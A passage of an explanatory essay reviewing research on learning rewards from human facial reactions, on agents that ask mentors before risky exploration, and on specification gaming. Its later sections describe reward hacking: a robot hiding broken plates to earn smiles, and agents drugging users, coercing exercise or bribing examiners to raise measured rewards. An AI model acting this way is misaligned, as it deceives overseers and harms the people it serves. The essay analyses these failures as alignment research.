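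The replay uses video only from moments when someone pressed a key, so it can't show whether expressions are still informative after people stop pressing, which is when they would be most useful. Li and colleagues list this as an open question. Trainers who stop because they are bored with the buttons may keep reacting, but if they stop because they are satisfied or no longer watching, as some of the Tetris trainers may have been, their faces may provide little further information.

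### The person's reward function as the hidden variable

Cui and colleagues removed the buttons altogether. They also gave the problem a formal definition, which they call learning from implicit human feedback. In ordinary RL, the agent receives its reward directly. In their version, the reward function belongs to the person, and the agent can't see it. The agent sees only reactions, which depend on that function in an uncertain way:

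x ~ Ξ(x | trajectory, Rᴴ)

Here x is an observed reaction (such as a few frames of video), Rᴴ is the person's hidden reward function, and the trajectory is what the agent has done so far. Ξ gives the probability of each possible reaction. The agent's goal is to get as much reward as possible under Rᴴ.

Under this definition, a smile is evidence about what the person wants and has no value in itself. This differs from Bill Hibbard's proposal to reward AI directly for human happiness. The problem is difficult because Ξ depends on everything that affects a person's face, including what the person expected the agent to do. A driver might shout the first time a car brakes for no reason and only sigh the tenth time, even though the driver's wishes haven't changed.

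Nobody can write down Ξ, so a system has to learn from examples how reactions relate to rewards. To collect them, researchers need situations where they already know what the person wants.

### EMPATHIC, step by step

For their system, EMPATHIC, Cui and colleagues first gave people a financial stake in a known reward. Each participant received $12 in poker chips and spent $4 per session to lease a simulated taxi, which drove itself around a small grid. Participants earned $6 for each passenger the taxi picked up, and lost $1 for each roadblock and $5 for each parked car it hit. The taxi switched at random between pursuing passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, which gave people plenty to react to. Participants could choose which vehicle to lease. The choice affected only its appearance, but the researchers hoped it would make people care more about how the taxi did.

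A camera filmed each participant alone in a room. Software called OpenFace then measured the movements of individual facial muscles and the position of the head in every frame. The system used changes in head position to calculate how fast the head was moving back and forth, which helps it detect nods and head shakes.

A neural network next estimates which of the three rewards (+6, −1 or −5) the person has just seen. It needs a stretch of video because reactions in the recordings tended to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event, when the person could see it coming, to 3.6 seconds after it. The window that worked best started at the event and ran forward, so the estimate comes slightly after the event. The network was also trained to predict gestures such as frowns, nods and eye-rolls, which two of the researchers had marked by hand in the videos. It receives no information about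 the game, so in principle the same network can interpret reactions to a different task.

The last step turns these estimates into a belief about what the person wants. The agent knows that passengers, roadblocks and parked cars are worth +6, −1 and −5 in some order, but doesn't know which is which. That leaves six possible reward functions. After each event, it updates the probability of each one with Bayes' rule:

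P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) · P(m)

In this formula, m is one of the six reward functions, q is the reward that m assigns to the event, and x is the person's reaction. Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock, and the network estimates from the person's face that the reward was +6 with probability 20%, −1 with probability 45%, and −5 with probability 35%. If all six reward functions were equally likely before, the probability of each of the two that make roadblocks worth +6 falls from 16.7% to 10%. The probability rises to 22.5% for each of the two that make them worth −1, and to 17.5% for each of the two that make them worth −5.

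A single facial reaction is weak evidence, but repeated reactions strengthen it. After ten roadblocks with the same estimates, −1 would be more than 3,000 times as likely as +6, though only about 12 times as likely as −5. The agent then drives according to the most probable reward function. This calculation treats each reaction as independent evidence, so if someone laughed at every crash and the network mistook the laughter for delight, the agent would become just as confident in a wrong answer.

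### What the EMPATHIC experiments found

Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched three sessions each. Before relying on a network, the six researchers tested whether they could interpret the faces themselves. They watched each participant's reactions next to a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three objects from best to worst. They scored the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. The six averaged 0.21, which corresponds to putting about 60% of pairs in the right order. The best scored 0.57, or 78% of pairs, and one scored below zero. Only the best researcher's result was clearly better than chance after correcting for the number of people tested. The faces did contain usable information, but most of the six struggled to extract it.

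The network also beat chance when Cui and colleagues tested it on a session from each participant that they had kept out of training (p = 0.0024). The result was weaker but still better than chance without the hand-marked gestures in training (p = 0.0207), so the gestures helped, but the method didn't depend on them. Learning the mapping from data also avoided a mistake in earlier systems, which had treated every smile as approval. In these recordings, smiles were common but hardly related to whether the taxi had made or lost money.

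The live test is closest to what advocates have in mind, because the agent learned from new people while they watched. Ten people took part in one session each. In nine sessions, the taxi earned more than a random policy would have, and in seven, the agent ended up giving the highest probability to reward functions that lead to the best driving. Its belief settled with little uncertainty in only three sessions. The COVID-19 pandemic forced the researchers to run the sessions in homes with unpaid friends, who hadn't practised driving the taxi. Cui and colleagues suspect that these conditions made the results worse, since payment was their main way of making people care about the score.

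They also tried the network on a real robot arm that sorted objects into a recycling bin, where only cans belonged. Fourteen participants watched seven sorting attempts each, and the researchers averaged the network's estimates of how positive their reactions were. Ranking the eight different attempts by these averages gave a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking. This is good evidence that some of what the network learned from the taxi game applies to another task. But the network's training data already included all fourteen people, and the averaging smoothed out individual differences that a household robot with one owner would have to handle. The robot also followed fixed movements, so the experiment didn't test whether it could improve from people's reactions.

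Samples this small can show that an effect exists much better than they can show how large it is. Nine successes in ten sessions would be surprising if the faces contained no information, but they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. The results also don't show how well the method would work for people unlike the participants, whose average age was 20.

The task was also unusually easy to learn from faces, because the agent knew which events mattered and had only six reward functions to choose between. When Cui and colleagues tried to predict something more detailed, such as whether each action was the best one available, their networks never did better than always guessing the average. One likely reason is that a face looks much the same from one moment to the next, while the right answer can change with every action. A robot learning a new household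 task would need much of this detail, either from faces or from another source of feedback.

### Later work on reactions

Researchers have since tested reactions with more people and in less controlled settings. In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) used webcams to film 194 people at home while they played two games of Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. The partner started helping early in one game and late in the other. Nobody asked the players to be expressive, and they were busy with their own spaceships, so this was closer to everyday life than watching a taxi in an empty room.

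The researchers then tried to predict which partner each player preferred. They started from the players' survey answers and added measurements of their faces, gaze and head movements. Adding these measurements raised the best model's score from 0.50 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect and simple guessing strategies score 0.25 to 0.33. Two other types of model improved by 0.03, and a fourth got worse by the same amount. Adding information about what was happening in the game raised the best score to 0.60.

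These gains are modest, and some may be due to luck, since each figure is the best result from several ways of preparing the data, and the facial data offered more ways to try. But the survey had already asked players how much they liked each partner and how annoying it was, so any real improvement from adding facial data means that faces can reveal something people's answers leave out. The study doesn't show how well faces would work without the survey, which is how a robot would have to use them to avoid asking questions.

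Other researchers have used people's reactions for a simpler task, detecting when a robot has made a mistake. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports that models could detect repeated errors across different interactions with the same person. The researchers did not test the models on new people, so a robot might first have to learn how its owner reacts. That would be less of a problem at home than in a shop or hospital. Detecting an error gives a robot less to learn from than a reward function would, but it could be enough to make the robot stop and ask what went wrong.

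Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks to serve whoever came by. They sometimes had it make mistakes on purpose, such as not putting a cup under the machine. The 49 participants consistently reacted to errors with words, expressions and movements, even though the robot had no face and did not converse with them. This supports the claim that people react without prompting from an experimenter, although they also reacted to other people and to phones.

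People react without effort, but someone has to install a camera and point it at them to record their reactions. *Why the face?* (2025), a study of how people respond to videos of human and robot failures, excluded 5 of 30 participants for reasons that included swinging earrings and a badly adjusted camera. Constant filming also reduces people's privacy. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could use the same technique to record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, and then make the messages more persuasive.

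One recent alternative also gets feedback without asking people for extra effort, but takes it from their actions. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot passes ingredients to a person making a pizza. The method relies on the assumption that the person's own actions roughly follow the same preferences they have for the robot's actions. For example, someone who works through the recipe in a particular order may want the ingredients in that order. In simulation, combining these clues with button presses gave better estimates of people's preferences, and tests with real users showed a similar trend. Such actions can be easier to interpret than a smile, but they are available only while the person is doing part of the work.

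## The case for asking a person before exploring

Comments and reactions come after the robot has acted. By the time its owner winces or objects, it has already pointed the knife at the child. Often the delay hardly matters, because the robot can do better next time, but some actions cause irreversible harm. Researchers who study *safe exploration* look for ways a learner can try new things without causing such harm, and one proposal is to ask a person first.

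### Why trial and error fails

Suppose an action carries a 1% risk of ruin each time. A learner that tries it 100 times survives with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 500 tries, the probability is below 1%. Halving the risk only doubles the number of tries before the probability of survival falls to 37%. Reinforcement learning depends on repetition. To learn from experience that an action goes wrong once in 100 times, a learner has to try it about 100 times.

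In some environments, a single exploratory action can do permanent damage. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with two actions. One earns a point on every step, and the other leads to a trap, a state in which the agent never earns anything again. If the agent doesn't know which action is which, no algorithm can guarantee that it avoids the trap, because any algorithm that works in this environment fails in one where the two actions are swapped.

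Researchers measure such failures as *regret*, the reward a learner loses relative to some standard, usually the best possible policy. A learner does well by this measure if its regret grows more slowly than time, because its average loss per step then shrinks toward zero. An agent in Kosoy's trap loses a point on every step forever, so its average loss never shrinks.

Most learning theory sets aside the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some proofs assume that the learner can always get back to where it was, and others that the world resets after each attempt, as a video game does. Researchers also commonly judge a learner only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up, so an agent in a trap counts as doing perfectly well because no policy could do better from there.

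### A theorem about curiosity

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that even a standard as forgiving as asymptotic optimality is dangerous to meet. An agent meets this standard if its expected reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

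Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation. An advanced agent in the real world that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost access to most tools as well. The theorem also covers other events. If the agent keeps getting opportunities to cause an event, it will eventually cause it.

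The proof needs one assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". Under this assumption, the agent can't reach a position where it gets nearly the maximum reward for ever. Suppose an agent tries some plan nine times and then gives it up for good. Everything it has seen is compatible with an environment in which the tenth try leads to maximum reward for ever, and in that environment the agent isn't asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies to every later try, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying every plan for as long as opportunities recur. If one of those plans destroys it with probability at least ε on each try, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which falls to zero as n grows.

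As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

The theorem reveals little about how soon disaster comes, and practical systems aren't guaranteed to succeed in every computable environment. An agent can also decline to explore. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 on every step and a second action that gives nothing until some unknown date, then 1 on every step. The date may never come. At the start, the agent does better to try the second action once, which is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. But if it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, a further try is worth at most 0.46,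 so it settles for the safe action. It may miss something better forever, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given the alternative.

Whether such an agent stops in time depends on its initial beliefs, so some knowledge of the dangers has to come from outside. Engineers can write a list of forbidden actions, train the agent in a simulation, or restrict it to actions it can probably reverse. Each method helps when the engineers have foreseen the danger. Kosoy argues for a human in the loop because, for any task a person can do, somebody already has the necessary knowledge. Much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, but the person can still use it to answer a question.

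### Three questions a learner can ask

A learner might ask a person "How good is this?", "May I try this?" or "What would you do?"

A learner that asks a person "How good is this?" gets back a rating. If the learner has already acted, the rating comes too late to prevent the action. If it is asking about a plan, a low rating is a reason to drop that plan but doesn't supply a safe one.

A learner can ask a person for permission with a question such as "May I try this?" Asking permission interferes least with the learner, which can follow its own plans unless the person objects. Cohen and colleagues compare this to keyhole surgery and think it is the better method wherever the person can recognise a dangerous plan.

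People often can't tell whether a proposed plan is safe. A homeowner who always cleans the bath with the same product may approve a robot's plan to add a second one, without knowing that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. If the robot asks "What would you do?", the homeowner gives a safe answer out of habit. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that in a complex environment, people may avoid dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of them. The drawback of asking what the mentor would do is that the learner explores only what the mentor would have done. In the main theorems about mentors, the learner always asks this question.

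### What a question is worth

Suppose a household robot is considering an unfamiliar cleaner for an antique table. With probability 0.95 the table comes up well, which is worth 10. With probability 0.05 the cleaner ruins it, at a loss of 1,000. The robot can act, leave the table alone, or spend 1 unit of its owner's time on asking for permission:

- Acting without asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5.
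- Leaving the table alone is worth 0.
- Asking, and acting only if the owner approves, is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5.

Asking avoids the loss and keeps nearly all of the gain. At these stakes, asking is better than acting whenever the risk of ruin is above 0.1%, and better than leaving the table alone as long as the risk is below 90%. But if the penalty for ruin were only 10, acting would be worth 9 and asking 8.5, so the robot should act without asking.

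*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) has the same structure. A robot can act, switch itself off, or let a human choose between the two. Call the action's value to the human U, and give switching off a value of 0. If the human knows U and chooses well, leaving the decision to the human is worth

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do alone. The two sides are equal if the robot already knows whether U is positive, so it gains nothing by asking in that case. If it is unsure, it has a reason to let the human stop it, provided the human is reasonably rational.

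The calculation for the antique table uses a known risk of 5%. A robot facing something new rarely knows the risk, so it needs another way to decide when to ask.

### Learning to ask less often

A learner that asks about everything is as safe as its mentor but saves no work. The goal of the theorems is therefore to guarantee both low regret and a query rate (the share of steps on which the learner asks) that falls toward zero.

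Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, for any computable environment, that explores only through a mentor. It sometimes hands control to the mentor, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn by watching. Because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of deferring goes to zero. Its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. When Mentee acts on its own, it can still misjudge a situation and destroy itself, and Cohen and colleagues don't claim that it is safe overall.

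The experiment placed Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of steps.

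#### Kosoy's delegating agent

Mentee's guarantee applies only in the limit. Kosoy proved how fast regret can fall, in a simpler world with a finite number of states and actions. The agent can delegate any step to a mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The advisor then acts, and the agent sees what the advisor did and what happened. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected reward and that of the best possible policy, with later rewards counting for less. If H is roughly the number of steps that the agent cares about, the theorem bounds its total regret and the number of delegations:

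regret ≲ H^(3/4), delegations ≲ H^(1/4)

If we ignore constant factors, an agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps would lose about 1,000 points, or 10% of the possible reward, and delegate about 10 times. With a horizon of 100 million steps, it would lose 1% of the possible reward and delegate about 100 times.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits. It picks one at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Kosoy assumes the advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take must be safe. If the hypotheses disagree about whether the advisor might take the action, the agent delegates to the advisor.

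The agent therefore delegates only when watching the advisor will be informative. With N hypotheses, its initial uncertainty is ln N, and each delegation removes at least a certain amount of it on average, which limits the number of delegations. The agent also drops any hypothesis that becomes too improbable, because otherwise a single far-fetched danger could keep it asking forever. This is a calculated risk, since the agent will occasionally drop the true hypothesis.

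Hypotheses let knowledge from one situation apply to others. For example, an observation in one room can rule out a hypothesis about the whole house. But the hypotheses must include the true one, and there must be few of them, because the regret bound grows more than thirtyfold when their number goes from 10 to 100.

Kosoy also assumes that the advisor has at least a small chance of taking a best action in every state. This lets the agent do better than the advisor in the long run. An advisor who chose at random among safe actions would meet this assumption, and an agent that always delegated to such an advisor would stay safe but would not learn anything.

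#### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A real robot never sees exactly the same kitchen twice, and nobody can list every kitchen it might enter. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity. On each of T steps, the agent sees an input x and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these probabilities, and regret compares the mentor's product with the agent's:

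regret = log ∏ μ(mentor's action) − log ∏ μ(agent's action)

Here the total regret, not just the average, has to go to zero as T grows. If an agent has a 1/T risk of dying at each of T steps, its average risk goes to zero as T grows, but its chance of surviving all T steps approaches about 37%.

Plaut and colleagues first proved that this is impossible in general. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, where the mentor's answer in one section tells the agent nothing about the others. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, but together they make catastrophe almost certain, even though the mentor would always have avoided it.

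Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must come from a known family that is simple enough to learn by standard methods when mistakes are harmless. And the environment must satisfy what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor would take action m(x′) in situation x′, then taking it in a similar situation x is nearly as safe as taking the mentor's action for x itself:

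|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The right-hand side is a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For example, if a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location.

On each step, the algorithm works like this:

1. A standard learning method predicts what the mentor would do.
2. The agent searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor did the same thing.
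3. If that situation is close enough, the agent follows the prediction. Now and then it asks anyway, at random, to improve its predictions.
4. If nothing close enough turns up, the agent asks, does what the mentor would do and stores the answer.

The total harm is at most the number of mistakes times the most harm one mistake can do. The learning method limits the number of mistakes. Local generalization limits the harm from each mistake, because the agent acts alone only near a situation where the mentor chose the same action. The number of questions is also limited, because a bounded space has room for only so many situations that are far apart.

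Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, generalised this argument to work with many different learning methods. If a single number is enough to describe each situation, their bounds grow as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Steps | Questions | Mistakes | Harm per mistake | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
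| 100 million | 1 million (1%) | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The agent makes more mistakes over a longer run, but it also applies a stricter test of familiarity, so the total harm still falls.

A robot that never leaves its charger could avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful, so the same paper also proves a result about reward. The agent's actions now determine which situations it meets next, and nothing ever resets. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, if both start from the same place. The theorem gives an algorithm whose regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than time.

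The proof splits the lost reward into the part lost because the agent ended up in worse situations than the mentor would have, and the part lost because it acts worse than the mentor in the situations it is in. Since the earlier algorithm never observes how safe its actions were, its guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues therefore choose definitions that track how far the agent strays from the mentor's path. The lost reward is then at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe, so as that regret goes to zero, the average loss per step does too.

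Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one may never do better than a mediocre mentor. In exchange, it can handle an infinite number of situations without a list of possible worlds.

### Mentors who make mistakes

In the antique table example, the owner always knew whether the cleaner was safe. If the owner instead approves a fraction m of the harmful plans, asking is worth 8.5 − 50m, so it is still worthwhile as long as m is below 17%. The mentor has to be more reliable when the possible outcome is worse. If ruin cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, the limit would drop to 1.7%.

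Kosoy rules out the problem by assuming that the advisor never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to make mistakes, but they guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, which doesn't ensure safety if the mentor is reckless. They reply that any high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, perhaps nobody should build the system. Cohen and colleagues likewise recommend a pilot as the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery. They say the mentor could also be an existing AI system that people already trust to be safe, even if it isn't very good at the task.

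These replies are sensible for surgery, where good mentors exist, but less helpful for tasks that nobody has done before, where exploration is most useful. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, and so answers the thousandth question as carefully as the first. Experiments with human overseers test that assumption.

The learner can also treat an answer as evidence that it may overrule. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives a regret bound for a learner that pays for an expert's answer and can then correct it. The part of the bound that comes from judging risk after seeing an answer depends on the number of answers bought, not the total number of rounds. Correcting answers could help when an expert repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake. It seems less promising for rare disasters, because a learner that discovers an expert's blind spots from experience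 may have to encounter a disaster first.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has asked about before, so it has to measure similarity perfectly. They acknowledge that this amounts to perfectly detecting unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem.

The measure of similarity also has to reflect differences in risk. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot would be close in size but far apart in danger. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the X-rays would place the two far apart. They add that the agent doesn't need to have this description, or to know L, as long as it is given the distance from the present case to the nearest stored one. Measuring that distance is easier than describing every situation correctly, but the reply is partly circular. A measure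 that puts the two spots far apart must already reflect the 3 mm threshold, and the agent needed help with unknown thresholds of this kind.

A more practical difficulty is that the agent may need to ask too many questions. If one number describes each situation, the upper bound on how often the agent asks falls to 1% of steps after 100 million steps. With ten numbers, the bound is still about 43% then, and it would take about 10^44 steps to reach 1%. A camera image contains millions of numbers. These are worst-case bounds, and a real robot might need far fewer questions because real situations are more regular. Plaut and colleagues say that when many numbers describe each situation, their bounds are barely better than asking at a constant rate, and that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent examples at the start so that it doesn't have to learn everything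 by asking.

Some researchers instead train the learner to recognise danger directly. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid states from which a robot can't recover alone, such as when its arm has pushed an object off the table. The robot can learn from a few such accidents because a person can pick the object up, but it couldn't learn this way about accidents that nobody can repair.

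### When nobody can answer in time

A question is useful only if the answer arrives before the learner has to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that it may be impractical to give every deployed system a human supervisor, and that a system may have to stay safe by itself until help comes. They study an agent that has no mentor but starts with a policy that works in familiar situations. On each step, the agent either follows that policy or abstains. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining always earns 0, and the agent doesn't learn what would have happened had it followed the policy.

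Liaw and Plaut proved that some caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret if the inputs can be extreme enough. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can safely find out whether acting would be worthwhile, and the agent can only keep abstaining. Their algorithm acts only in a trusted region around familiar situations, and only where its experience so far doesn't show that acting is harmful. Its average regret goes to zero when the inputs come from one fixed distribution, though the bound gets much worse as the number of features grows.

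The agent never has to wait for an answer, though it needs a safe way of doing nothing. A robot that is unsure about a table can leave it alone, but a car at motorway speed or a surgical robot halfway through an incision can't simply stop. Designers have to give these systems a fallback, such as pulling over or holding still until a surgeon takes control, and the systems have to detect an unfamiliar situation early enough to use it.

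## The objection that systems will learn to produce the reaction itself

Suppose a household robot breaks a plate while its owner is out. The owner will frown on seeing the pieces but smile if the robot has hidden them and the kitchen looks tidy. Unless the owner finds the hidden pieces, training that rewards the robot for smiles teaches it to hide them. This is *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. It is also *feedback gaming*, because the robot earns good feedback by influencing the person giving the feedback instead of doing the task well.

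A robot needs very little intelligence to hide a plate, but sceptics argue that the same incentive would be far more dangerous in a system capable enough to control people. They developed this argument mainly in two disputes, one about smiles and the other about heart rates and exam results.

### Hibbard's happy machines

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought laws are always ambiguous and a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving machines something like love. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into more intelligent machines as their basic source of reward, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the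 machine had just done. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and count the predictions as reward.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine maximising average happiness might raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He suggested a mother's love as the model instead, since a mother values each child and attends to the one in need. He also wanted the machines to have no interests of their own.

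In a 2006 draft of a book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked whether a network trained on pictures of smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, a sufficiently powerful machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, because they are much easier to make than happy people.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction, because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. Hibbard wrote in an email that by the time anyone could build a super-intelligence, its recogniser would be more accurate than any human.

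### Telling things apart and classifying them

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky agreed that a super-intelligence could tell a human smile from a tiny molecular smiley face. Any program can do that by checking whether two images are identical. Deciding which images count as smiles is a different problem, because the training examples don't determine the answer.

Three black-or-white pixels can form 8 different pictures, which can be sorted into smiles and non-smiles in 256 ways. If someone labels five of the pictures, 8 of those ways still fit every label. A black-or-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 2^65,536 possible versions, so people can label only a minute fraction of them. How the learner classifies the rest depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not others.

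Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story that he says may not be true. Army researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified 100 new photographs perfectly but failed the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. A much larger network could have made the same mistake, because the labels fitted equally well whether the network was sorting the photographs by tanks or by weather.

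The right classification also depends on its purpose. A person sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though the smile is only paint. Hibbard already knew what he wanted the machine to do, so he found it obvious that a molecular smiley face doesn't count as a smile.

More training examples would help, but Yudkowsky doubted that programmers would supply the important ones in time. An early system can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them in vast numbers, they outweigh any frowns from its programmers.

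Hibbard gave his best answer in a later email. He argued that people understand one another because they mostly agree on what belongs in a category. A sufficiently intelligent learner rewarded for agreeing with people would learn the same categories, and people agree that a smiley face isn't human. By then he had also given up the idea of a fixed recogniser. In a design from 2004, one learning process recognises happiness and keeps improving as people agree or disagree with it, while another learns actions that lead to what the first recognises as happiness.

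Yudkowsky thought that using people's agreement as the reward moved the problem up a level, because the system could then get its reward by building tiny speakers that say "Yes! Good job!"

Large language models have made part of Hibbard's answer more plausible. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can easily explain why a smiley face is not a happy person. But this knowledge prevents the failure only if the part of the system that assigns the reward uses it. Otherwise, training can push a model toward what its designers measured even when the model accurately represents what they meant.

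### When the recogniser is right

Suppose Hibbard's recogniser never makes a mistake. The system could still give everyone a drug that makes them happy. The recogniser would correctly report happiness, and the system would collect its reward. Yudkowsky raises both this kind of failure and the smiley faces, but they need different remedies:

| What the system does | Real smile? | Real happiness? | What people wanted? |
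|---|---|---|---|
| Makes molecular smiley faces | No | No | No |
| Wires people's faces into permanent smiles | Yes | No | No |
| Gives people a euphoric drug | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does its work well | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A better smile detector would reject the smiley faces, and a detector of real happiness would also reject the faces wired to smile, but neither would reject the drug that makes people happy. Engineers can improve a recogniser by training it on more examples that fool it, but protecting people from manipulation would require a reward that depends on how their happiness came about.

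Hibbard and Yudkowsky had already argued in 2003 about a drug Yudkowsky called "euphoride". Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would have a model of the world that connects happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with addiction. He said that a baby's love for its mother starts with warmth and milk and grows into something richer, and he expected the same of machines. He also said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a tape recording.

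This is a good reply if the drug wears off and leaves people miserable, since a machine that predicts the misery would count it against the drug. If the drug has no after-effects, a better model of the world only makes the machine better at finding the drug. Hibbard's example of his wife is also weak evidence, because he presumably cared about much more than her voice. Yudkowsky later complained that Hibbard predicted the machine's behaviour by imagining himself in its place.

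In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky describes how the proposed target in such arguments tends to move from smiley faces to pleasure, then to happiness, to "true happiness", and finally to doing what people mean. Each target is closer to what people want than the one before, but harder to write down as a reward.

### Silver and Sutton's measured rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), David Silver, who led the development of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, proposed that AI systems should learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. In most training on human feedback, an expert judges an answer before anyone has tried it. Someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than someone who has only read it. If the expert fails to appreciate a good strategy, the system never learns it.

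They call signals that come from the environment "grounded" rewards. Examples include heart rate, exam results, profit, carbon dioxide levels and a person's report of pain. For a user who wants to get fitter, the simplest version might be a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ · heart-rate score + w₂ · hours of sleep + w₃ · steps taken

Silver and Sutton suggest computing the reward with a neural network instead of the sum. On the lower level, the system learns to increase the reward. On the upper level, the user says how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the network's weights. If the user is exhausted from walking, for instance, steps might count for less and sleep for more. A little human feedback can then guide a lot of learning. Hibbard's 2004 design was similar, in that people's agreement also trained the part that gives out the reward.

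Silver and Sutton expect some safety benefits. An agent could notice that its behaviour distresses people and change course. If an agent started turning everything into paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another when somebody games those goals. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and accept that people have fewer chances to step in when agents pursue long-term goals on their own.

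Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align reinforcement-learning agents, agrees that the most powerful future AI will probably learn this way. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that nobody knows how to make such an agent care about people, and that this proposal doesn't help.

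He starts with the fitness example, where an agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. It could increase sleep by drugging the user, and improve heart rate by forcing the user to exercise under threat of death. For a user who wants to learn Spanish over five years, it could bribe whoever runs the exam. Shaking the tracker gives the recogniser false data. Forcing the user to exercise is worse, because the measurements are accurate and the harm falls on the person.

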